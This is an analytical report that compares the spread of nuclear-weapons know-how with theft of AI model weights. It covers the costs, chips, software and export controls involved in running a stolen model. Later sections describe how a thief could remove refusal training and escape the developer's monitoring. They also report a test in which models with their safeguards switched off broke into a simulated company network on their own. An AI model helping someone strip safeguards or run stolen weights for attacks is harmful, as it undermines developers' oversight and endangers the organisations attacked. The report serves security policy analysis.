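The Livermore laboratory in California is a better test in one respect, because it did not have to produce its own fissile material. The US government opened it in September 1952 as a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read the Los Alamos documents and use the national stock of fissile material. Very few had designed a bomb. Many came from a group of about forty at Berkeley, roughly half of whom had recently finished their doctorates.

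Dennis considers Livermore's early failures an excellent example of how hard it is to build a bomb without experience, even in the same country as Los Alamos and with the same classified files. The laboratory's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

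Livermore's failures are weak evidence for this reading because the laboratory was not trying to use what was in the files. Its leaders had decided not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two devices relied on an untried material. The evidence would be strong if Livermore had built a Los Alamos design and it had failed. The failures may show only that the new idea was a poor one. Experienced designers at Los Alamos might have spotted this sooner, but bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard to ask them.

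Other countries did better at their first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that, as far as anyone knew in 1995, every first test outside the United States had worked, and that this counts against a strong version of their argument. Those countries had generally prepared for years and wanted a device that was sure to explode, whereas Livermore tested its first device about six months after opening. Caution and time seem to have made up for much of the skill they lacked.

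### What Pakistan and Libya received

Pakistan reportedly received fuel as well as a design, which should make it the clearest test. A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, described the deal in accounts that reached The Washington Post. Its reporters Smith and Warrick wrote in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. The uranium came with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested, according to NDTV's summary of the story. Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009) reports that Pakistan's foreign ministry called the story "baseless". China had also denied the transfer when American officials raised it privately, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon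 research* (2009).

Writers who accept that the transfer took place disagree about how much it helped. The Post reported that it "significantly speeded" Pakistan's work. Dennis thinks it had minimal effect, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build what was in the drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official who said that having a recipe does not mean the first cake will come out right, and they cite a report that the Pakistanis took several years to learn how to build the design.

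These accounts may be compatible. Mastering a proven design could have taken Pakistan several years and still been faster than inventing one, but nobody offers an estimate of how long inventing one would have taken. The date of Pakistan's first test, 1998, doesn't show when its engineers were able to build a bomb, because political considerations also affected the timing. By Khan's account, the Chinese uranium stayed in storage until 1985. That could mean that Pakistan's engineers were not ready for it, or that its leaders had decided not to use it.

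Libya is even weaker evidence. It bought equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network but built nothing. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the complete production system Khan apparently promised, and points out that Muammar Qadhafi had already bought advanced Western weapons that his forces could not operate. A buyer in that position also depends on the seller for every repair and cannot easily tell whether the goods are sound.

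We cannot judge from Libya's case what a determined Libya could have done with the bomb design, because its engineers never got as far as trying to build a bomb from the drawings. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain and before it had made any fuel for a bomb. A shortage of skill probably slowed its work on enrichment and may have made the programme easier to give up.

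### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 managers at Livermore decided to find out how far a country could get in designing a bomb without any secrets. They asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience to design one from published sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because people at the time worried about which country would get the bomb next and how many would follow.

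The rules show how seriously the managers took unwritten knowledge. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the weapons designer James Frank explains that all messages between the physicists and the supervising committee had to be in writing, so that nobody could give anything away with a raised eyebrow. The physicists could ask Livermore staff to run calculations or experiments using open techniques. The staff answered only the question asked, even when they could see that the physicists were heading the wrong way. The team spent about three person-years on the project before handing in a final design, and almost half of that time went to writing reports.

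Whether the design would have worked is still partly secret. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that it would have made an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima. But two Livermore reviewers, in a critique that censors have largely blacked out, wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) concluded there was no evidence of success and suspected the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also leaves the result open.

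Documents released since then support the physicists. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has posted the 1969 report, in which Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that this fact was not classified. The State Department described the design as "workable" in a notice from the time. The bomb would therefore probably have exploded with some force, though the public cannot tell how much.

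This is strong evidence that by the 1960s a good physicist with a library could work out much of what Fuchs had given the Soviets. The physicist probably had to be better than average, since Frank said the three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of research published since 1945. A stolen design was therefore worth much less in 1967 than in 1945.

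We can learn much less about construction from the experiment. Its managers had excluded fuel production, engineering and fabrication, where Britain and the Soviet Union had most of their trouble. The physicists could also ask Livermore's experienced staff to run experiments for them, which a small country would have had to learn to do for itself. Frank did not think the result showed that blueprints were enough. He told his audiences that a stolen set might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on.

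### How countries acquire the missing skill

Some of what people call tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, although they had all the materials and plenty of information. They traced the problem to a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts. Finding it probably took them weeks, but the remedy would fit in one sentence, and anyone told it could have avoided the problem. A designer's judgement is different, if the man who gave up on his textbook was right. Spies can pass on knowledge that is merely unwritten if they know to ask for it, and recipients can often discover it by trial and error.

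Governments have usually acquired the second kind by educating their own people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for countries that wanted the bomb. Carrigan says this exodus never came. Successful programmes nearly always used their own citizens, and early on sent some abroad to train in foreign laboratories, often nominally for nuclear energy. South Africa did this in the 1960s. Dennis mentions a possible exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist whom Iran apparently brought in as an instructor.

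Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He concludes that a country without it will probably fail more often early on, spend more, and take longer, but will be difficult to stop if it has the resources and makes the bomb a priority. The cases support this view better than the stronger claim that designs are useless without experienced people, because no determined, well-funded state in them had both fuel and a design but still could not build a bomb. They don't give a reliable figure for the delay, since almost every programme was also short of fuel.

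### Skill built into equipment

The delay can also shrink as people build machines that do the skilled work. In Dennis's example, the polymerase chain reaction, people worked out which parts of the procedure mattered and standardised them, and manufacturers built a machine that does the repeated heating and cooling automatically. Similarly, a company can now order a particle accelerator for industrial use without hiring anyone like Lawrence's students to build it.

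Sociologists call a technology a black box when people can use it without knowing how it works inside. Computers have made some of the work at Los Alamos a black box in this sense. During the war, a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, spent weeks doing the arithmetic for the implosion bomb on mechanical calculators. By the mid-1990s, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, a government could easily buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

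Iraq tried to buy as much as it could of what it needed beyond a design. Its programme began in the mid-1970s and had plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce, and advanced equipment from Western companies, but Iraq still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. Its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, without settling on one. International inspectors dismantled the programme after the war, and one assessment named a lack of skilled personnel as its main weakness.

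Iraq also had trouble because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards the harder route of enriching uranium, and because foreign governments intercepted some of its purchases. But its experience suggests that a country that buys machines for separate steps needs further skill to make them work together. Someone who copies an AI model's weights still needs some skill to run the model but, unlike Iraq, has no unfinished designs to complete.

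## What can someone do with a copied weight file, and how soon?

To use copied weights, someone also needs the model's architecture, software to run it, enough suitable chips, and engineers who can get everything working together. How much of this is public depends partly on whether the developer meant to share the model.

| What the recipient needs | If the developer published the model | If someone stole a secret model |
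|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Comes with the weights | Secret, but engineers can probably work out most of it |
| Software to run it | Free programs, often ready on the day | The same programs, but someone has to adapt them |
| Chips | For sale or rent, subject to export controls | The same |
| Engineers | Many companies employ them, and the developer often helps | The same, without the developer's help |

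The architecture is probably the smallest problem. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes further than RAND and says outright that the weights reveal it. The file consists of blocks of numbers whose sizes show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The sizes do not show every operation between the layers, so some guesswork may remain.

### The size of the file

A weight file's size depends on how many weights, or parameters, it holds and how much space each one takes. Developers can shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, mainly because Moonshot stored some parts more precisely. Many hard drives for home computers hold more than that.

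Copying a large weight file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access to it, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). RAND says the file's size helps defenders by making unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. After a leak, the size mostly affects which computers can run the model.

To run a model at a useful speed, engineers load the weights into the chips' own fast memory. Umans, a small company that sells access to open-weight models, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that running K3 required either two servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each or one server with eight of the larger B300 chips. A single B200 server has 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, slightly too little for K3.

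### What it costs to make a model and to run one

The most expensive training runs now cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A thief saves more than the cost of the final run, because that run is only a small part of the work. Developers also pay for experiments, training data generation, and models they never release.

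Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. Final runs made up 12 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures exclude researchers' pay. The research group Epoch AI estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing leading models such as GPT-4.

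DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, is a more recent example than GPT-4 of what a model costs to run. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) calculated in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips could produce a million output tokens for about 16 cents while giving each user 50 tokens a second. One copy writing at that speed all year would produce about 1.6 billion tokens for roughly $250.

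That figure assumes a full rack shared efficiently among many users. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* lists DeepSeek's price as $3.48 per million tokens, so buying the same output from DeepSeek would cost about $5,500. The article puts the lower end of OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices at $25 per million, which would raise the total to about $39,000. An agent also processes many input tokens, which cost extra. Even so, a year's work from one copy costs a tiny fraction of a training run.

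Serving a model to the public costs far more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue and profit margin imply that it spent another $2.7 billion running models for customers. By the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and can charge less. A thief would gain more by using the model for its own work, though its supply of chips would limit how much it could do.

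Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks a recipient of the weights also needs compute for inference, the architecture, and enough understanding of machine learning to set the model up, but he considers all of this small compared with producing the weights. The figures support him on cost. The skill required is harder to judge from a budget, since the bomb programmes had trouble with work that looked minor on paper.

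### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it took up about 130 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3.

About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta had made this easier by publishing the architecture and some code for running the model. Hobbyists and researchers later built many variants. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

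In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that people soon suspected was Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. According to the press report that RAND cites, the leaked model's performance was close to GPT-4's. Users ran and modified it although they had only the compressed version. Mistral released a stronger model about a month later.

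The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are better evidence of how quickly outsiders can start using a leaked model than of the damage from losing a company's best secret model. Neither seems to have done its developer lasting harm, but Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and Mistral had moved on from the model it lost. Even the evidence about speed is limited, because both models were small enough to run on ordinary computers, unlike today's leading models.

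### How fast outsiders ran published models

Open-weight releases provide evidence about larger models. When a developer publishes weights, everyone gets the same file at the same time, and other companies' progress with it is easy to follow. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, a news article from the time, outside companies were quick to offer Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in 2025, including Groq, which designs its own chips. Two releases in 2026 are much better documented.

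DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Shan and colleagues, who measure how well different chips run AI models, tested it from the first day. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran it on Nvidia chips immediately, and most setups for the newer chips had no major problems. Huawei's Ascend chips also ran it from the first day.

On AMD's MI355X chip, V4 Pro at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, much slower than most people read. AMD's engineers replaced the slow stopgap code piece by piece, and by day 26 they had increased the output more than a hundredfold. The chip now beat Nvidia's older H200 in some conditions. On Nvidia's B200, better software alone raised output per unit of electricity by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

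DeepSeek gave the Chinese chip makers Huawei and Cambricon early access to the model but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Huawei's success is therefore weak evidence of what a thief could do, since a thief would get no such help. AMD, which was closer to a thief's position, needed less than a month. Nvidia did well without early access, probably because most programmers write for its chips first. However, the teams behind vLLM and SGLang may have seen the design beforehand, since their software was ready as soon as the weights came out.

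That dependence on Nvidia could hinder a recipient who has to use other chips. Much AI software relies on CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with Nvidia's hardware. According to Shan and colleagues, only Nvidia's software could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on the day each was released, a little over a year before V4.

The obstacle has since become smaller. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that four Chinese chip makers had V4 running on release day. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that a Beijing research institute had adapted the smaller V4-Flash to more than eight kinds of chip within days. These claims come from the organisations that did the work, and AMD's first day shows that "running" can mean very little. But the problem would probably delay a recipient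 without Nvidia chips by weeks rather than years.

Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, was a harder test for the programs that run models because of its size and unusual design. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that most of the assumptions built into such programs failed somewhere. SGLang and vLLM, which are both free, could still run it on release day. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. With sixteen Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM's developers got 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with a small extra model that predicts the next words for K3 to check.

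Umans offered K3 to its customers before the end of that first day. It had no agreement with Moonshot and no advance briefing, only the public download. Its first setup, on sixteen B200 chips, could safely handle just two agents' sessions at a time and jammed with four or eight.

Umans tried several other arrangements and within a week had opened the model to all its customers on sixteen B300 chips. In tests, that setup generated at least 32 tokens a second for each of 64 simultaneous requests. Umans was advertising its service, but it also reported what went wrong, and its speeds are similar to those another company published. A large commercial service needs more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to GMI Cloud, which rents them out.

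The same-day launch depended on work that others had done with Moonshot's help. Five days earlier, vLLM (2026) had announced that its developers were preparing for the release. It said Moonshot had contributed code for one of the hardest parts, reusing earlier computation when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. LMSYS also worked with Moonshot and Nvidia. Baseten had the weights early, and its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* explains that engineers had to write code for the model's structure, fast routines for its new kinds of layer, and software to handle requests and answers.

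Someone who stole a secret model with an equally unusual design would have to do all this alone. The month AMD spent on V4 is the best available estimate of how long that might take, but it may be too low, because AMD's engineers had a published description of the design and could compare their results with a version that already worked on Nvidia chips. A small team working in secret might need a few months.

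### Getting the same quality as the developer

A model can run and still give bad answers. Nvidia's program for running models, TensorRT-LLM, had a number fixed in its code at 4,096, which suited earlier DeepSeek models, but V4 Pro needed 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have stopped the program, so for more than a week its default settings produced faulty text without crashing immediately. Shan and colleagues found the mistake and wrote the fix.

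Smaller faults are common too. The programmer Simon Willison complained in August 2025 that AI companies tend to publish weights with only "loose instructions" for running them. These faults affect agents most, because agents work by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a code editor. The model learns in training to write these calls in an exact format, and they can fail if the software around it changes that format slightly.

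Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that the performance of its own model, Kimi K2, varied between the businesses offering it. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the early complaints to wrong settings for how the model chooses its words, but further testing still found widespread differences between outside services and Moonshot's own. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who tried to match Moonshot's results advises users to get a corrected template, the code that arranges messages and tool descriptions before the model reads them. Baseten says that most quality problems come from the software around the model, although people usually blame compression of the weights.

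Moonshot responded by publishing tests that show whether a copy is working properly. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers. Moonshot wrote that the weights are open and "the knowledge to run them correctly must be too." A thief might get the weights without the settings, the template or the tests, and could not ask the developer for them.

These gaps are more like the lapse that destroyed Iranian engineers' centrifuges than like a weapons designer's judgement. Finding them by trial and error is also far easier with a model than with a bomb, because each attempt takes minutes and destroys nothing. If the developer sells access to the same model, the thief can compare its answers with those of the stolen copy. Outsiders with good instructions can get the details right quickly. Umans' first setup for K3 passed all 44 of its tool-calling checks, and its production setup passed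 42.

The program that turns a model into an agent may be a bigger loss to the thief. It decides what information to give the model, carries out the model's commands, and returns the results. GMI Cloud says that switching between such programs can change scores on coding tests by 10 to 26 points. This is a vendor's figure, and it concerns programs for testing models rather than developers' own products. If it is roughly right, a stolen model could perform noticeably worse than the same model in its developer's product.

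But good agent programs are available for free. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 percent on one coding test using mini-SWE-agent, a simple public program. A recipient could start with a program like that and use the stolen model to help improve it. The developer's own program would still be worth stealing, but a recipient could do useful work without it.

### Losing the developer's safeguards

Someone who runs their own copy of a model also escapes the developer's control. A company that sells access to its model can monitor what customers do, block some requests and close accounts. It can do none of this when a copy runs on somebody else's computers. RAND says that misusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is then "eminently feasible".

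Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the weights, so a copied model will at first refuse the same requests. But both Nevo and Banerjee say that whoever holds the copy can remove the refusals with further training. A developer therefore can't rely on refusals to prevent misuse of a copied model.

A paying customer can already use a model that is on sale, but has to accept the developer's rules and prices and may lose access at any time. Escaping those limits may be much of what a thief gains by stealing the model. Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief abilities that nobody outside the company has, which is why Banerjee thinks unreleased models are the more valuable target.

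How much harm the missing safeguards could cause depends on what the model can do. Anthropic, which keeps its own models' weights secret, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But a copy of a model that could give real help with an attack would stay dangerous even after its developer had built a better one.

### How much of the know-how is in the file?

Using a copied model takes almost none of the know-how that went into making it. Soviet and British bomb builders had good information but still had to learn from their own mistakes. Someone who copies weights does not have to repeat the developer's failed experiments, and the model works just as well for a person who has no idea how the developer made it.

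The recipient still has to know how to run large models, but open-weight releases have made that skill common. Many companies now run such models and share much of their code. The Soviet Union had no such industry to learn from in 1945. A recipient with good engineers and the right chips could probably get a stolen model working within days if its design was familiar, and within weeks or a few months if not. Matching the quality of the developer's own service might take somewhat longer.

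The file reveals much less about how to build a successor. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else about the developer's research, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. So Nevo's judgement that the other requirements are small holds for using the model, as long as the recipient can get the chips.

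## How far does a shortage of chips limit the use of stolen weights?

A thief who has the weights and free software to run them still needs chips. The Soviet Union had a description of a working bomb for four years before it had the plutonium to build one. If chips are as hard to get as plutonium was, a country that stole a leading model might also have to wait years to make much use of it.

### What chips and fissile material have in common

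Like plutonium in the 1940s, AI chips are expensive and in short supply. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and buyers want more than manufacturers can make, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one large data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion.

Few companies can make the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and that one Taiwanese company, which manufactures chips designed by other firms, makes most of the chips in American data centres. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mainly from three suppliers.

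The United States restricts exports of AI chips, much as General Groves tried to keep uranium from other countries. His plan failed because the Soviets found more ore. A country short of chips has a harder task than finding ore, because it has to build factories and the machines that go in them. In 2019 the first Trump administration got the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that wants tighter controls on China, Chinese factories still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale and make almost none of the fast memory that AI chips need.

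### Where the comparison breaks down

Finished chips are much easier to get than fissile material. Companies buy and rent them for ordinary business, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers. With so many other buyers, no government could buy up most of the chips the way Groves bought up most of the known uranium when hardly anyone else wanted it.

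Large numbers of chips also cross borders illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through 2025, counting each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Other buyers lied to the manufacturer. According to the House committee, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made nearly three million parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which passed them on to Huawei despite a US export ban on Huawei.

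A company can also use chips that never enter its country, by renting them over the internet. There was no equivalent for plutonium.

A bomb destroys its core, so every new bomb needs more plutonium, whereas chips can be reused to run almost any model that fits in their memory. A country that bought chips for chatbots or video recommendations can load a stolen model onto them the same day. The Soviet Union had no plutonium in 1945, but any large country that stole a model today would already own many suitable chips.

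Someone with half as many chips as a rival can do about half as much work, provided the chips can hold one copy of the model, whereas a bomb maker with half the necessary plutonium can't build a bomb. But chips become outdated within years, while plutonium-239 lasts for thousands of years.

### How many copies could run?

Suppose the stolen model takes up one terabyte, about two thirds as much as Kimi K3, and the thief has Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the model and leaves 128 gigabytes for the requests it is working on. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could run 12,500 copies.

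If a request needs 4 gigabytes of working memory, each copy's spare 128 gigabytes are enough for about 30 requests at once, so the data centre could handle 375,000 at a time.

The same calculation gives a rough figure for each country. Stanford HAI put the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, probably as of late 2025. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the table counts each H100-equivalent as one H200.

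| Who has the chips | Number of chips | Copies of the model | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with one server | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| One large data centre | 100,000 | 12,500 | 375,000 |
| China | 1.7 million | 210,000 | 6 million |
| The United States | 12.3 million | 1.5 million | 46 million |
| All other countries | 3.1 million | 390,000 | 12 million |

The figure for China agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which implies a total of about 2 million.

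The estimates of copies are less certain than the estimates of chips, because H100-equivalents measure speed, while a copy also needs enough memory to hold the model. An actual H100 has only 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need 13 of them, or in practice two eight-chip servers. But H100-equivalents understate the memory of older chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts Nvidia's A100 as slightly less than a third of an H100, although many A100s have just as much memory.

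The model's size matters just as much. A four-terabyte secret model would cut every copy count in the table to a quarter, and the small group would need four servers. The figure of 4 gigabytes per request could also be far too low for agents working on long tasks, as Umans' trouble with its first setup for Kimi K3 suggests. A good operator would probably spread each copy over more chips, running fewer copies but often getting more work done in total.

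Stocks of chips have also grown since Stanford HAI made its count. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google, more than China's total in the table.

### Uses that need only a few copies

A group with one server is among the smallest owners of chips, but one copy of the model may be enough for some dangerous purposes, such as finding flaws in software. A single serious flaw can expose thousands of organisations, and an attacker needs to find it only once.

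The best evidence on what this costs comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a UK government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

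Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $168 for seven hours. A hundred attempts of that length would cost $16,800. A shortage of chips would hardly hinder anyone at that price.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than intended. Because the safeguards were off, the result is a poor guide to what a paying customer could do, but that condition is realistic for a stolen model, since a thief would also run it without safeguards.

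The lack of defenders matters more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier of the two successful models, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws. But it scored only 52 percent on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and failed to break into fully hardened targets. A well-defended company might therefore have caught an intruder that moved unopposed through Zero Energy. But many organisations are not well defended, and an attacker whose attempts cost little can move on to the next one.

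In the 1940s, a leak of atomic secrets could not have made a small group dangerous, because only a state could produce the fuel for a bomb. A small group with stolen weights would lack many things a state has, but it could buy a server to run the model for a few hundred thousand dollars, or rent one.

### Uses that need very many

A shortage of chips would limit a thief far more in work where output grows with the number of copies running. Suppose handling one request for an hour were worth an hour of an office worker's time. Copies can run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works. All the chips in China would provide the working hours of 27 million people, less than 4 percent of the country's workforce. The chips in the United States would provide the working hours of more than 190 million people, more than the whole American workforce.

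Both figures are far too high as forecasts, because they ignore physical work and assume that every chip runs this one model. The difference between them is more informative. A country with China's stock of chips could use a stolen model to automate some industries or government departments, but it would need many more chips to automate most of its economy.

The most important use of stolen weights might be automating AI research. Banerjee gives the hypothetical case of an unreleased model that speeds up its developer's research fivefold, and argues that a country that stole it could get the same speedup and might leap ahead. One large data centre would seem to be enough for this, since it could handle 375,000 requests at once, far more than the number of researchers at any AI company.

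But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, which is partly why final training runs made up so little of OpenAI's research compute in Denain and Wu's estimate. Thousands of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test, and chips used to run more copies couldn't be used for experiments. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would probably speed up its research much less than the leader would. A shortage of chips would limit research less in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can often check ideas without large experiments.

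### Export controls in late 2026

The size of the gap depends partly on American policy, which loosened and then tightened during 2026. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. But in January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licences case by case for the H200, which is one generation older. The licences cap volumes and require testing in the United States.

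IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. That many could run 125,000 more copies of the one-terabyte model, which would raise the table's figure for China by more than half. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could go to leading Chinese AI companies after Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

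Until November, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes that renting abroad was still generally legal in April. ByteDance, for instance, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia, which on their own could run 4,500 copies of the model.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round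 existing controls. Overseas data centres with customers in the restricted countries must also identify who uses their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The rule could make it much harder for a Chinese company to rent tens of thousands of chips. It will probably do little to stop someone from renting one server through a front company, since an order that small looks like any other small customer's. Enforcement against larger buyers has been slow. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open when the new rule came out. Congress is considering several bills that would go further, including one to track chips after export.

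Controls on weights are much weaker. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American export control on them, covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations unless their developers had published the weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and moved to withdraw it. The November 2026 rule concerns access to chips and their design and manufacture, so it does not restrict the export of weights.

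The withdrawal of the export control on weights probably makes little difference to theft, because such a control mostly affects companies that want to move their own models abroad lawfully. Stealing trade secrets was already a crime, and a spy willing to commit it would also have ignored the licence requirement.

### Does compute keep the leader ahead after a theft?

A shortage of chips would arguably limit what China could gain from stealing an American model's weights. The original developer would still have the model, and the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. American companies could therefore get far more work from the same weights, and they would have more compute for training a successor. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals a leading American model but has far fewer chips to run it on.

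China would struggle to close the gap by making more chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that smuggling finished chips would not be enough either, because China would need millions of them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the shortage will worsen as demand for compute grows.

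Newer chips widen the lead further. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Much of that gain goes to those who can buy the latest chips, which the United States does not let China do.

The best reply is that a thief with stolen weights doesn't have to train the model, and training is where a shortage of good chips matters most. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Chinese chips can already run finished models such as DeepSeek V4. The House committee says that Chinese companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips mostly for inference, which is less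 demanding. A theft would therefore leave China with only the inference to do, which its own chips can handle.

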